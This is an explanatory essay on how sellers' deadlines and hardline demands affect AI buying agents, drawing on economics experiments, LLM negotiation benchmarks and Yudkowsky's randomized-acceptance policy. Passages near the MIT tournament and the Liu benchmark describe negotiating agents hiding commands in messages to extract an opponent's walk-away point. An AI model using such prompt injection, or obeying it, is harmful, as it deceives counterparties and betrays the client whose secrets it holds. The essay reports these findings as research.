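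This argument assumes that a returning buyer can only accept or refuse the seller's price. An agent can also make its own offers, and it might even do better by coming back to haggle, since two equally patient parties with no alternatives would settle near 80. The argument also assumes that the seller recognises the agent as a returning customer. Online shops can sometimes do this with tracking software, but a program that asks for a fresh quote without naming its client may look like a new customer. A public price also limits the danger, because if the seller's list price is 95, the agent knows before noon that it can probably still buy at 95 tomorrow.

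### Taking 90 now or waiting for another quote

Suppose the seller's offer of 90 lapses today and a second supplier will answer tomorrow. Taking the offer gains the client 10. The second supplier is equally likely to quote 75, which would gain the client 25, or to have nothing to sell, which would leave him with no deal. Waiting gains him 12.5 on average, so the agent should wait.

An agent with an agreement bonus of 8 chooses differently. Buying at 90 today is worth 18 to it. Buying at 75 tomorrow would be worth 33, but it has only a 50% chance of getting that price, so waiting is worth 16.5 and the agent buys today.

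If the seller's offer stayed open until the second supplier answered, the client would gain 25 half the time and 10 the other half, or 17.5 on average. The short deadline lowers his average gain by 5 even when his agent makes the right choice.

| | Take 90 now | Wait, and the offer lapses | Wait, and the offer stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's average gain | 10 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Value to an agent with a bonus of 8 | 18 | 16.5 | 25.5 |

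An agent with no bonus for reaching a deal should wait whenever the chance of the 75 quote is above 40%. With the bonus, it waits only above 55%. The bonus also makes the agent more vulnerable to a bluff. If the chance of the 75 quote is 50%, an agent without the bonus waits even when it is certain that the seller's offer will lapse, but an agent with the bonus waits only if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the seller will still take 90 tomorrow.

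Some clients would rather have the sure 10. If the client's factory will stop without the goods, the agent should count the loss from going without them. Unlike a bonus, that loss falls on the client.

Giving the agent equal credit for a deal with either supplier works when both are sure to sell, but not here, because waiting may end in no deal at all. The chance of that is one half, so the bonus of 8 lowers the gain the agent will settle for by 4. An agent without the bonus will accept an exploding offer of up to 87.50, while one with the bonus will accept up to 91.50.

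The seller has to know which kind of agent she is facing. If she asks 90 with a deadline, the agent with the bonus buys at once and she gains 30. The agent without the bonus leaves, and she gains nothing if she keeps to the deadline. An open offer at 90 would have sold half the time and gained her 15 on average.

Even against the agent without a bonus, she can profit from a deadline by asking 87.50, which gains her 27.50 for certain. With an open offer, she does best by asking nearly 100 and selling only when the second supplier has nothing to offer, which gains her about 20 on average. The client expects about 12.50 either way, so her gain from the deadline comes at the expense of the second supplier, who never gets to quote.

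A one-hour deadline is short only if other suppliers take more than an hour to answer. Armstrong and Zhou give the example of a life insurer whose quote is valid for 10 days, when the medical tests for a rival quote take longer. An AI agent can ask twenty suppliers for a price in the first minute, so a one-hour deadline restricts it less than it would a person, but the agent can't hurry a supplier who takes two days to reply.

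Short deadlines don't always help the seller. In Armstrong and Zhou's simplest example, a buyer meets two sellers in turn, and each is equally likely to suit him. If he can freely return to the first seller, he picks the better offer, so she makes the sale half the time. If her offer explodes, he takes it only when it is at least as good as what he expects from the second seller.

Suppose each seller's offer has an 80% chance of gaining the buyer 20 and is otherwise worthless, for an average of 16. The buyer will then take the first offer 80% of the time, so the deadline helps the first seller. If each offer instead has a 20% chance of gaining the buyer 25 and otherwise gains him 5, the average is 9, and he takes the first offer only 20% of the time. A seller therefore gains most from a deadline in a market where most offers are decent and a few are terrible. *Exploding Offers* models a buyer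 deciding how long to leave a bid for an asset open. It finds no simple rule for the best duration and concludes that "almost anything can occur".

A seller can also offer a discount for buying immediately. Armstrong and Zhou work out prices for two competing sellers with no costs, whose buyers value each product at anything from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood and can compare the two for free. If each seller had to charge everyone the same price, that price would be about 41. When sellers can charge returning buyers more, they ask about 45 for an immediate purchase and 51 for a later one. A buyer who takes the discount of 6 therefore pays about 4 more than he would under a single price. An agent should compare a "today only" price with what other sellers charge and ignore the size of the discount.

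### What a real deadline did in the laboratory

Gneezy and colleagues designed a game in which, in theory, adding a deadline moves nearly all the money from one player to the other. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens, worth five cents each. If the responder refuses, the proposer must either raise the offer by at least one token or end the game with nothing for either player. With no deadline, a responder who cares only about money should keep refusing until the offer reaches 24, because the proposer would always rather give up another token than get nothing. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token, when there is no time left for a better offer.

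In one experiment, 96 people, mostly students in Boston, played 25 games each. Responders accepted 13.3 tokens on average with no deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute deadline and 10.5 with a one-minute deadline. With a surplus of 40, a buyer in the responder's position would pay about 79, 82 and 83, respectively.

Proposers gained by waiting. In the one-minute games, 87.5% of the agreements came in the last ten seconds. The delay also led to more failed games. People reached agreement in 78% of the games with a one-minute limit, compared with 87% of those without a deadline. Counting failed games as zero, the one-minute limit raised the proposer's average from 10.2 tokens to 11.3 and cut the responder's from 11.7 to 8.2, so most of what responders lost was wasted in failed games.

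Competition strengthened the deadline's effect. In another version, the proposer could abandon one responder and start again with another. Responders accepted 10.6 tokens without a deadline and 8.5 with a three-minute one. In the last five games, when the players had experience, they accepted only 7.1, equivalent to a buyer paying nearly 89.

Even these proposers got far less than the 24 tokens that theory allows them, probably because people turn down insulting offers. An agent that accepts any gain would take them. The responders in this game could not make offers, but a buying agent usually can. If the ship really sails at noon, the agent can also wait until the last moment and offer 65, leaving the seller to accept or lose the sale. This doesn't work against an artificial deadline, because the seller can refuse and extend it.

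### Retaliation after accepting

A person who accepts an exploding offer may still resent it. Lau, Bart and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Exploding Offers Can Blow Up in More Than One Way*, with people playing an employer and a job candidate. INSEAD Knowledge, published by the researchers' business school, describes a version with 102 MBA students. If the candidate accepted the job, each side got €80. If she held out, she had a 50% chance of another offer, which would pay her €200 and the employer nothing.

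The employer could make an exploding offer, which the candidate had to answer before learning whether she would get the other job, or an extended offer, which let her find out first. After accepting, the candidate had to either add €40 to the employer's payment or subtract €40 from it, and neither choice affected her own payment.

Candidates punished the employer after 55% of the exploding offers they accepted and 10% of the extended offers they accepted. An accepted exploding offer was therefore worth about €76 to the employer on average, compared with €112 for an accepted extended offer. Only 32% of the MBA students accepted an exploding offer, which made sense because holding out was worth €100 on average. In a repeat with a more general group, the punishment rates were 39% for exploding offers and 6% for extended ones.

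Many employers made exploding offers anyway, 39% of them in the first study and 55% in the second. Lau and colleagues found that these offers substantially lowered the employers' own payoffs, mainly because of retaliation. People who would accept exploding offers themselves tended to make them, apparently assuming others would accept too. Prompting people to think through the consequences reduced the number of such offers.

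Retaliating was easy in the game because the candidate lost nothing by it and had no neutral option. A real employee who resents her employer can work less hard or leave early, but she may lose something by doing either.

An AI agent that never retaliates could remove this check on sellers, though this is an inference, because Lau and colleagues tested only people. An agent that has bought the goods at 90 under pressure will pay the invoice and, if it keeps no record of the seller, deal with her next month as though nothing had happened. The difference might not show in a seller's first few deals, since the prospect of punishment was not enough to deter many employers in the experiment. It would show later, because a seller who deals with forgiving agents doesn't lose money through resentment and so lacks that reason to stop making exploding offers. A client could restore some of the check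 by having the agent record which sellers rushed it and ask them for quotes last the next time.

### How a few early acceptors can change a market

An agent that gives in to short deadlines can also harm other buyers. Niederle and Roth (2009), in *Market Culture*, studied this in a laboratory job market with five firms, of quality 1 to 5, and six applicants, of quality 1 to 6. Each member of a matched pair earned the product of their two qualities, so total earnings were highest when the best firm hired the best applicant, the next-best firm the next-best applicant, and so on. But firms learned about the applicants through three signals spread over nine periods, so a firm that hired early was partly guessing.

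In one version of the market, firms could make exploding offers and acceptances were binding. In another, applicants could hold any offer until the end. In a third, firms could make exploding offers, but applicants could withdraw an acceptance for a small fee.

By the last five rounds, almost all the offers firms made in the binding version were exploding offers. In 71% of these markets, somebody accepted a job when only the first signal was available, and in all of them the first acceptance came before the last signal. Nobody accepted until all the signals were out in 77% of the markets where offers had to stay open and 60% of those where applicants could withdraw.

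The total loss was modest. Participants earned 93% of the highest possible total in the binding version, compared with 96% with open offers and 98% with withdrawable acceptances, excluding one session in which an applicant never accepted anything. Random pairing would have achieved 75%. The loss fell mainly on the strongest participants. The best firm earned 16% less than it did with open offers, while the second-weakest firm earned 45% more.

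Niederle and Roth explain how a few applicants can shift the whole market. If some applicants won't turn down an offer unless they already have a better one, weak firms can capture promising applicants early with exploding offers. Strong firms that wait will find these applicants gone, so they start to make early offers too. The applicants who would have waited then have less to wait for, so they also accept early.

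Buying agents with an agreement bonus could act like the applicants who can't say no, though nobody has tested this with AI agents. Sellers who set short deadlines would win orders before slower suppliers could quote. A supplier who would have quoted 75 might find few buyers left and stop quoting, and then even a patient agent would lose by waiting. The effect would be weaker for suppliers who can serve any number of customers, because each firm in the experiment had only one place to fill.

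### Agents that lose track of time

Language models negotiate through text and often have no clock. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents running the same model negotiated a job contract with seven terms, such as salary, holidays and location. Each pair had four, five or six minutes, and each message used as much time as it would take to say aloud. Some pairs learned the time limit only at the start, while others saw the number of seconds left with each message.

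GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT when the researchers ran the tests in late 2025, reached a deal in 4% of its negotiations when it knew only the original time limit and in 32% when it also got updates on the time left. The offers had about the same combined value to the two sides in both cases, but the odds that an agent would accept a given offer were more than six times as high with updates. When the researchers limited the number of messages instead of the time, the model reached a deal in at least 98% of its negotiations, so it could bargain well enough.

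These agents failed by haggling until time ran out rather than by giving in too soon. That mistake loses the client a deal that both sides wanted if the deadline is real, though the agent might call the seller's bluff by accident if it is artificial.

The agents closed even more deals when each message arrived with the words "Deadline approaching-act with urgency", but not the time left, than when they saw a countdown in seconds. The study added these words to the other side's message, where a seller would also put a false claim of urgency. If a model responds to the words themselves, a seller might get an acceptance just by writing them. That is a guess, because the study used the reminder only when the deadline was real and showed it to both agents. It also measured only how many deals closed, not how the two sides divided the gains, so it can't show whether a hurried agent accepts worse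 terms.

The effect differed greatly between models. With updates, GPT-4.1 closed 72% of deals, up from 45%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost none either way, so its results are little evidence about its sense of time. In follow-up tests in May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues told agents to estimate, before every move, how much time was left. This raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 2% to 36%, more than the 24% it reached with a countdown, but GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than with no help. All of these models date from 2025, and the researchers did not compare them with human negotiators.

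A client can give his agent a clock, which is simpler than relying on the model to track time. The clock should count down to the client's own deadline, such as the day his factory runs out of supplies. The agent can then treat the seller's noon deadline as a claim to test, like her claims about rival buyers.

### Rules that blunt the tactic

Some real markets have rules similar to the open-offer and withdrawal rules in Niederle and Roth's experiment. More than 350 American universities subscribe to a Council of Graduate Schools resolution that gives applicants until 15 April to reply. If a university presses a student to answer earlier, the student may accept and then give up the place by that date, so the university gains little by pressing.

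Hospitals in the United States used to recruit trainee gastroenterologists with exploding offers, almost two years before the job began. When the profession reintroduced a central matching system, it adopted a similar rule, which let applicants resign from a post they had accepted early and enter the match. In 2006, 121 of the 154 eligible programmes took part and filled 98% of the places they offered in the match.

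In the worked example, a right to withdraw would nearly cancel the cost of the deadline. The agent accepts 90 today. If the second supplier quotes 75 tomorrow, the agent pays a fee of 1 to withdraw and the client gains 24. Otherwise, the client keeps the gain of 10. The average gain is 17, close to the 17.5 from an open offer. The bonus then does no harm, because the agent no longer has to give up a certain deal to wait for a better one.

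People don't always dare to use a right to withdraw after accepting an offer. Law students almost never go back on a promise to a federal judge, according to research that Niederle and Roth cite. Many judges agreed to hire only after a common date, which moved hiring later, but judges still made offers that expired immediately. In a survey, students most often said they had accepted a job on the first day. An AI agent wouldn't be embarrassed to withdraw, so it might use the right far more often than people do, and sellers might then raise their prices or refuse to grant it.

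Some short deadlines serve a purpose. A seller with one item can't offer it to the next buyer while the first is still thinking. Hospitals had the same problem before they used a central match, because they had a fixed number of training posts and had to make offers one after another. When the rules encouraged them to leave offers open, they ran out of time to get through their lists of candidates.

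The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits a trader from falsely telling consumers that a product or its terms will be available for only a very limited time in order to rush their decision. Armstrong and Zhou mention it in slides on their research as an attempt to ban this kind of high-pressure selling. A seller who would still take 90 tomorrow breaks the rule if she tells a consumer that she won't. The rule doesn't prohibit offers that sellers really do withdraw, and Armstrong and Zhou's analysis suggests that many sellers would withdraw theirs, since they profit from charging returning buyers more. The directive protects consumers, so a firm that buys through an agent can't rely on it.

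A seller's lie about a deadline is hard to prove because most customers who leave never come back to check. An agent can ask for the same price one minute after a noon deadline with almost no effort, and record the answer.

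## What hard tactics have won from language models in tests

A seller who demands 95 earns more than an even split would only if the agent accepts more than 57% of the time, so a test of hard tactics needs to measure both the hardliner's share when there is a deal and how often talks end without one. Researchers have tried such tactics on language models in several settings, but their definitions of hard bargaining range from insults to a flat refusal to move.

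### Insults and begging

In an early test, described in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had pairs of language models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, bargain with each other in software they built called NegotiationArena. In one game, Player 1 holds $100, and the two players can exchange offers for several rounds on how to divide it. Both get nothing if they fail to agree.

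The researchers gave some copies of GPT-4 a persona as Player 2. They told the "cunning" copies to be sly and to insult and humiliate their opponent, and the "desperate" copies to beg. Player 1 was always an ordinary GPT-4, and each pairing played 80 games.

An ordinary Player 2 almost never got more than half of the money. A cunning one got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff was about $49, roughly the same as an ordinary Player 2's, because some of its games ended with no deal. If it took $65 in every deal, failing in a quarter of its games would lower its average to $49. The same share of a surplus of 40 is just under 20, which the seller could get from an even split without insults. Each failure lost the pair $100, and the cunning player's average did not fall, so Player 1 bore the loss from the extra failures.

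Bianchi and colleagues report that pretending to be desperate also raised a model's payoffs, by 20% against the standard GPT-4. Neither persona committed to a demand, so GPT-4 was conceding in response to the wording of the messages.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a true ultimatum. GPT-4 had to accept or reject a share of 10 units, with 20 trials for each possible amount. In the classic game, with one offer and one reply, it accepted nearly every offer above zero. Accepting one unit in ten is like paying 96 in the worked example. The researchers then added a turn, so that Player 2 made the last offer and GPT-4, as Player 1, replied to it. GPT-4 still had to choose between the offer and nothing, but it now accepted small offers much less often than large ones.

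GPT-4 sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name in its reasoning. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that it had learned the textbook answer and applied it only when it recognised the game. The success of a seller who demanded 96 from such a model might depend on how closely the talks resembled a textbook problem.

Player 1 also kept a larger share when the players had $10 billion to divide than when they had $100, averaging almost 79% of the larger sum. GPT-4 also made plain mistakes. When the goods were worth about ten times as much to the buyer as they had cost the seller, the buyer's first counter-offer was higher than the seller's asking price in 41% of games. Current models are unlikely to make that mistake so often, so these results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what a seller would gain today.

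### High opening prices

Bianchi and colleagues also found that the seller's first price predicted the final one, with a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the two always rose together. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), and each model played 100 bargaining games against a copy of itself. The correlation was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

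This suggests that a seller can gain by opening high, but it doesn't prove it, because the models chose their own opening prices. A seller that opens high may also concede slowly, and the slow concessions could explain the high final price. To isolate the effect of the opening price, researchers would have to set it at random.

The models' opening prices also revealed little about their costs. The seller's cost varied from 20 to 40, but the models often opened at the same round figure, such as 50, so a buying agent can't tell from such an opening price how low the seller could go.

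Ríos and colleagues also had six models bargain with one another over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played 20 games in each role against every opponent. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller and badly as a buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, although it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks. None of the models was told to be tough, so these differences came from their default behavior.

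*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares models with people in negotiations that include six deliberate imbalances of power. People adapted to the situation and the other side's position, while the models tended to fix on one end of the range of possible deals, regardless of their leverage. A buying agent with that habit might concede as much to a seller who has no other buyers as to one who has five, so a seller without other buyers would have little reason to admit it.

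### A tournament of negotiating styles

In February 2025, MIT researchers held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and each agent bargained with every other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes about 120,000 negotiations between agents written by 253 participants. The version published later covers more than 180,000, according to *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* (Walsh), an article from MIT's business school.

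The agents haggled over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini and could walk away, so they differed only in their instructions. A larger model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). One of the researchers checked a sample of the scores.

Dominant agents earned more points than others when they reached a deal, but the deals were worth less to the two sides combined. Warm agents earned fewer points per deal but reached deals more often. In the rental and job negotiations, the extra deals were enough for warm agents to earn more overall.

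The two accounts differ on whether dominance itself loses deals. In the earlier version, Vaccaro and colleagues found that it had no clear effect on the deal rate, while Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to end in an impasse. Both could be right if the aggressive agents lost deals because they were cold rather than because they were dominant. Vaccaro told Walsh that "cold or ruthless" agents tended to do worse. A seller who politely holds out for 95 might then keep more of her deals than a rude one. But the competition measured the style of the agents' instructions, not whether the agents ever moved from a demand.

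Impasses may also be less common with today's models than with GPT-4o-mini, which closed far fewer viable deals than newer models did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A newer model might put up with a cold opponent and close anyway, so coldness would hurt the hardliner less. Jared Curhan, who ran the competition with Vaccaro, also cautioned Walsh that a side with very poor alternatives may stay at the table however badly the other treats it. An agent buying parts for a factory that is about to stop production is in that position.

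The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, a technique unrelated to holding firm. It hid commands in its messages to make the other agent reveal its bargaining position. Whenever the other agent then offered less than it had revealed it could give, the first agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Other agents rated their dealings with it among the worst 4% in the competition. The final ranking included those ratings, so it did not win overall.

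The overall winner prepared carefully before making an offer, including by working out its walk-away point and what the other side might want. It claimed more value than 93% of the agents and reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. That was one of the highest deal rates in the competition, so many agents must have failed to reach a deal in more than a fifth of their negotiations.

### Opponents that never change course

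An agent instructed to be dominant can still give way. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues also tested models against fixed strategies in bargaining over a set of items that each side values differently. One strategy always agrees, one always leaves, and one insists on a deal that favours itself.

Playing against the strategy that always agrees shows whether a model will take advantage of a pushover. The strategy that always leaves gives a baseline, since nobody can get a deal from it. The selfish strategy is the hardliner. A model that gives in to it gets little, while one that refuses gets only what it would have had without a deal.

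Smithline and colleagues then treat the choice of negotiator as a game. They estimate how well each negotiator does against every other and look for equilibria, mixtures of negotiators in which nobody would gain by switching to another kind. This matters because a hardliner's average tournament result depends on which other negotiators enter.

In the worked example, suppose that everyone either insists on 35 of the 40 or accepts whatever is offered, and that two accepters split evenly. A hardliner gets 35 from an accepter and nothing from another hardliner. An accepter gets 20 from another accepter and 5 from a hardliner. If a quarter of the population are hardliners, insisting earns about 26 on average and accepting about 16, so more people would start to insist. The two do equally well when three-quarters are hardliners, and everyone then averages less than 9. The same tactic would therefore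 look excellent in a tournament with few hardliners and poor in one with many.

The selfish strategy is a better stand-in for Schelling's committed seller than an insulting persona is, because it really can't concede. But unlike Schelling's seller, it gives its opponents no evidence that it can't.

### Stonewalling, low offers and urgent wording

SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the test whose simulated counterparty offers exactly an agent's walk-away point once the agent reveals it, also measures how agents cope with particular tactics. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, used it to test 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The agents negotiated refunds, medical bills, rents and private sales for a simulated client. Each situation appears seven times, once with a cooperative counterparty and once with each of six tactics, so the results show how much difference each tactic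 makes.

The main measure is "faithful success". To succeed, an agent must reach a deal within its client's limits when one is possible and make no deal otherwise. It must also keep the client's secrets, including those limits, and ask for approval where it needs to. The table gives the average over the 17 models and the change in the share of negotiations in which the agent broke one of these rules.

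| Tactic | What the counterparty does | Faithful success | Change in rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperates | 38% | |
| Low offer | Starts low and concedes slowly | 30% | +6 points |
| Stonewalling | Falsely claims that its offer is final | 29% | +3 points (not clear) |
| Information request | Uses a pretext to ask for a secret or the limit | 35% | +4 points |
| Urgency | Claims the offer will lapse, but keeps improving it | 37% | +1 point (not clear) |
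| False authority | Invents a legal or company cap | 38% | None |
| Prompt injection | Hides a command in its message | 25% | +16 points |

Low offers reduced faithful success for 16 of the 17 models, and stonewalling reduced it for 12. When a company or other institution stonewalled, the agent could always appeal to someone higher up, although the counterparty denied this. Agents appealed in only 56% of these cases. When the stonewaller was another person's agent, it gave way after two firm refusals. All of the stonewallers in this test were therefore bluffing, so the stonewalling result measures how well agents call a bluff.

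Faithful success does not measure price. An agent that buys at 99 for a client who values the goods at 100 succeeds, provided the client has approved the purchase and the agent has kept the client's secrets. A stonewalling seller could therefore take nearly all of the surplus without lowering the agent's score. The same problem weakens the reassuring result for urgent wording. The urgent counterparty kept improving its offer just as the cooperative one did, so an agent that took the first acceptable offer would get a worse price than if it had waited, yet still count as a success. Sehgal and colleagues' test of deadline warnings did not measure the terms of the deals either.

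Liu also tested a scripted "hardball" agent that never conceded anything. The counterparty walked away in 97% of cases, so the agent closed 3% of its negotiations and won 2% of the available surplus. A careful script that shared useful evidence, appealed against final offers and hid its limit closed 82% and won 70% of the surplus. The best language model also closed 82% but won 32% of the surplus.

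These figures depend on a rule that Liu chose. From the fifth turn on, the counterparty leaves if the agent makes two proposals in a row far beyond what the counterparty could accept. The script's demands were evidently that extreme. A hardliner who knew the counterparty's limit and demanded slightly less would not trigger the rule and would get a deal, because the counterparty accepts any offer within its limit. The careful script also had an advantage, because Liu wrote it knowing how the test generates its cases.

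The largest model Liu tested has 120 billion parameters, and he did not include the leading commercial models. For one mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-9B, he also tried instructions and software guards meant to make the agent more loyal. One set of instructions, taken from another loyalty test, reduced rule-breaking but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by 7 points. The deals lost by making an agent warier of the counterparty can therefore outweigh the benefit to its client.

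### Aggressive instructions in a real market

The strongest evidence that tough wording makes little difference comes from Anthropic's marketplace, where agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Some employees asked for friendly bargaining, while others wanted aggressive bargaining, including one who told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The company ran the market four times with the same people and goods, and used Claude to identify from the interviews who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

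Items offered by aggressive sellers were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference that could easily be chance. Those that sold went for about $6 more, but their sellers had also asked about $26 more on average. After adjusting for asking price, the gain was around $1, which is also too small to distinguish from chance. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, but this difference could be chance too.

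A hardliner's asking price is part of the tactic, so the $6 shouldn't be dismissed altogether. These sellers asked for more, received somewhat more and did not sell noticeably less often. But Anthropic did not assign the instructions at random, so these sellers may also have had better things to sell.

The data are also too limited to rule out a useful effect. Calculating from the reported statistics, I find that the result for aggressive buyers is compatible with a saving of about $3 or an extra cost of about $4.50. The median item sold for $12, so a $3 saving would matter. Anthropic found no evidence that aggressive instructions help, but its test took place in a friendly market where the agents had little reason to walk away or bluff.

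The choice of model had a clearer effect. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. Across all four runs, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did and bought it for $2.45 less. In one case, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold it for $35. This was partly because Haiku first asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down, while Opus asked for $60 and attracted competing bids.

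The people with the weaker model mostly did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals the same as the others did, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one of the mixed runs and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. A client who lost money to a hardliner might be equally unaware, because he sees what his agent paid but not what another agent would have paid.

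*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* describes the same pattern on a larger scale, in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. More capable agents increased the total gain from bargaining and also took more from weaker opponents, though the gap in capability mattered less in a treaty negotiation game than in two games about dividing items and budgets. *LLM Rationalis?*, however, reports that models do not negotiate better as they improve. The two papers are probably measuring different things, since a model can earn more than a weaker opponent and still fail to adjust to its own leverage the way people do.

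### Models that refused to back down

In simulated nuclear crises, language models have refused to concede at all. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each side publicly announced what it would do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war.

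Eight of the options were concessions, from minimal ones to total surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The most accommodating action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

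In games without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games against the other models and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games. In games with a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. GPT-5.2 had been restrained in the open-ended games and had done what it announced, so its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. A buyer whom every seller knows to be reasonable is in a similar position.

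Under a deadline, the same reputation misled GPT-5.2's opponents. In one game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear strike and won.

The reversal rests on few games, and the crises with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of deadline and story, though he thinks the models behaved consistently enough to suggest that the deadline was the cause.

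There are several reasons why a model that never backs down in this game might still pay 95 for goods worth 100:

- Conceding in the crisis meant losing ground to a rival, and every game had a winner and a loser. An agent that accepts 95 still gains 5 for its client.
- Some of the stories told the models that backing down would cause allies to defect. A buyer who gives way on one purchase may face no such consequence.
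- The two sides moved at the same time, so neither could make a concession that took effect only if the other stopped. In a sale, paying 95 ends the dispute at once and at a known price.
- A deadline in the crisis turned the losing side's position into a final defeat, which gave it a reason to gamble. When a deadline passes in a sale, the deal is lost to both sides, and nobody wins by holding out.

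The models may also have played national leaders as books and films portray them. By contrast, GPT-5.4, a later model in the same series as GPT-5.2, closed more than 95% of the viable price negotiations that Zhang and colleagues gave it. The same family of models can therefore look stubborn in a crisis game and accommodating in a price game, and neither game is enough to predict how an agent will behave in a different kind of setting.

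### Commitment and tone

These tests suggest that aggressive wording gives the side that uses it a modest advantage at best. The cunning GPT-4 and the dominant agents at MIT won better terms in the deals they made, but GPT-4 lost enough deals to cancel its gain, and Anthropic found no clear gain from aggressive wording. There is better evidence for using a stronger model, choosing the price well and knowing the other side's limit. Qian and colleagues' statistical agents, for instance, did best by estimating what the others would accept.

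Few of these tests used a seller who really couldn't move, and none shows what such a seller would get. Liu's stonewallers were bluffing, and Payne's models were free to break their word. Smithline and colleagues' selfish strategy couldn't move, but its opponents had to guess that from its offers. Nobody in these tests showed a buying agent proof of a binding commitment, such as the seller's bet.

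A simple experiment could separate the effect of commitment from the effect of tone. A program would demand 95 from the same buying agent in four versions, polite or insulting, with or without evidence of commitment that the agent could check, such as a public record of the seller turning down lower offers. If the agent paid 95 in more than 57% of trials with a polite seller who offered no evidence, a seller could beat an even split without a threat or a binding commitment.

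## Refusal policies that make hardline demands unprofitable

A client can make a demand of 95 unprofitable by having his agent accept it less than 57% of the time. The obvious safeguards keep the agent out of deals that lose money but still let it pay 95 every time.

### A fixed limit and limited authority

The client can set his walk-away price before the talks start, at 100, or at 90 if he has the second supplier. This limit stops purchases at a loss, and payment software that rejects any higher price would enforce it whatever the seller writes. The developer can also score the agent only on the client's gain and count a failed negotiation as zero. The agent then gets no reward merely for closing a deal, which stops it from settling too early.

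If the client has no other supplier and the seller really won't go below 95, neither step helps, because a gain of 5 is better than nothing.

The client could also limit the agent's authority, so that it can close at up to 80 but must ask him about anything higher. The seller then waits for the agent to ask, and the client faces the same choice between 5 and nothing. The limit helps him only if he can't raise it and the seller knows that, as with Schelling's delegates. Even then, a rigid limit of 80 loses every deal with a seller whose costs are 85, and the deal with a seller who would take 81 and honestly thinks that fair.

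### Accepting some of the time

A better policy makes the high demand unprofitable without ruling out the deal. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the principle in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). His example is a four-round game between two programs that can read each other's code. Each scores 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if neither ever does. Suppose the first program will cooperate in only three rounds and demands that the second cooperate in all four, which would give the first 14 and the second 9. The second program would score more by accepting 9 than by refusing and getting 8, but if it were known to accept 9, it would never get a better offer.

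Yudkowsky proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one. This rule would allow scores of 11 for the greedy program and 10 for the other. The greedy program gets less than the 12 it could have had from the fair bargain, so it gains nothing by claiming a different idea of fairness, and both programs still do better than 8.

This version needs no randomness if the goods can be divided. Suppose the seller has ten units, each worth 10 to the client and 6 to her, and insists on 9.50 a unit. The agent buys five. She gains 17.50 instead of the 20 she would have made by selling all ten at 8, and the client gains 2.50. Yudkowsky added that the agent has to consider the seller's other opportunities. If she can sell the other five to someone else at 9.50, she still gains the full 35, so the policy costs her nothing.

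A single item can't be halved, but the chance of buying it can be reduced. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016) proposes that a responder always accept a fair offer and accept an unfair one with a probability that depends on how much the other side is asking for. Let F be the seller's gain at the fair price and G her gain at the price she demands. If the agent accepts with probability p, she expects p × G, which is less than F whenever

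p < F / G.

At a price of 95, F is 20 and G is 35, so p must be below 57%. If the agent accepts 55% of the time, the seller's expected gain is 19.25 and the client's is 2.75. The table applies the rule to other prices, with acceptance rates set a little below the maximum so that the seller's expected gain falls slightly as she asks for more.

| Price demanded | Maximum acceptance rate | Rate used | Seller expects | Client expects |
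|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 85 | 80% | 79% | 19.75 | 11.85 |
| 90 | 67% | 65% | 19.50 | 6.50 |
| 95 | 57% | 55% | 19.25 | 2.75 |
| 99 | 51% | 49% | 19.11 | 0.49 |

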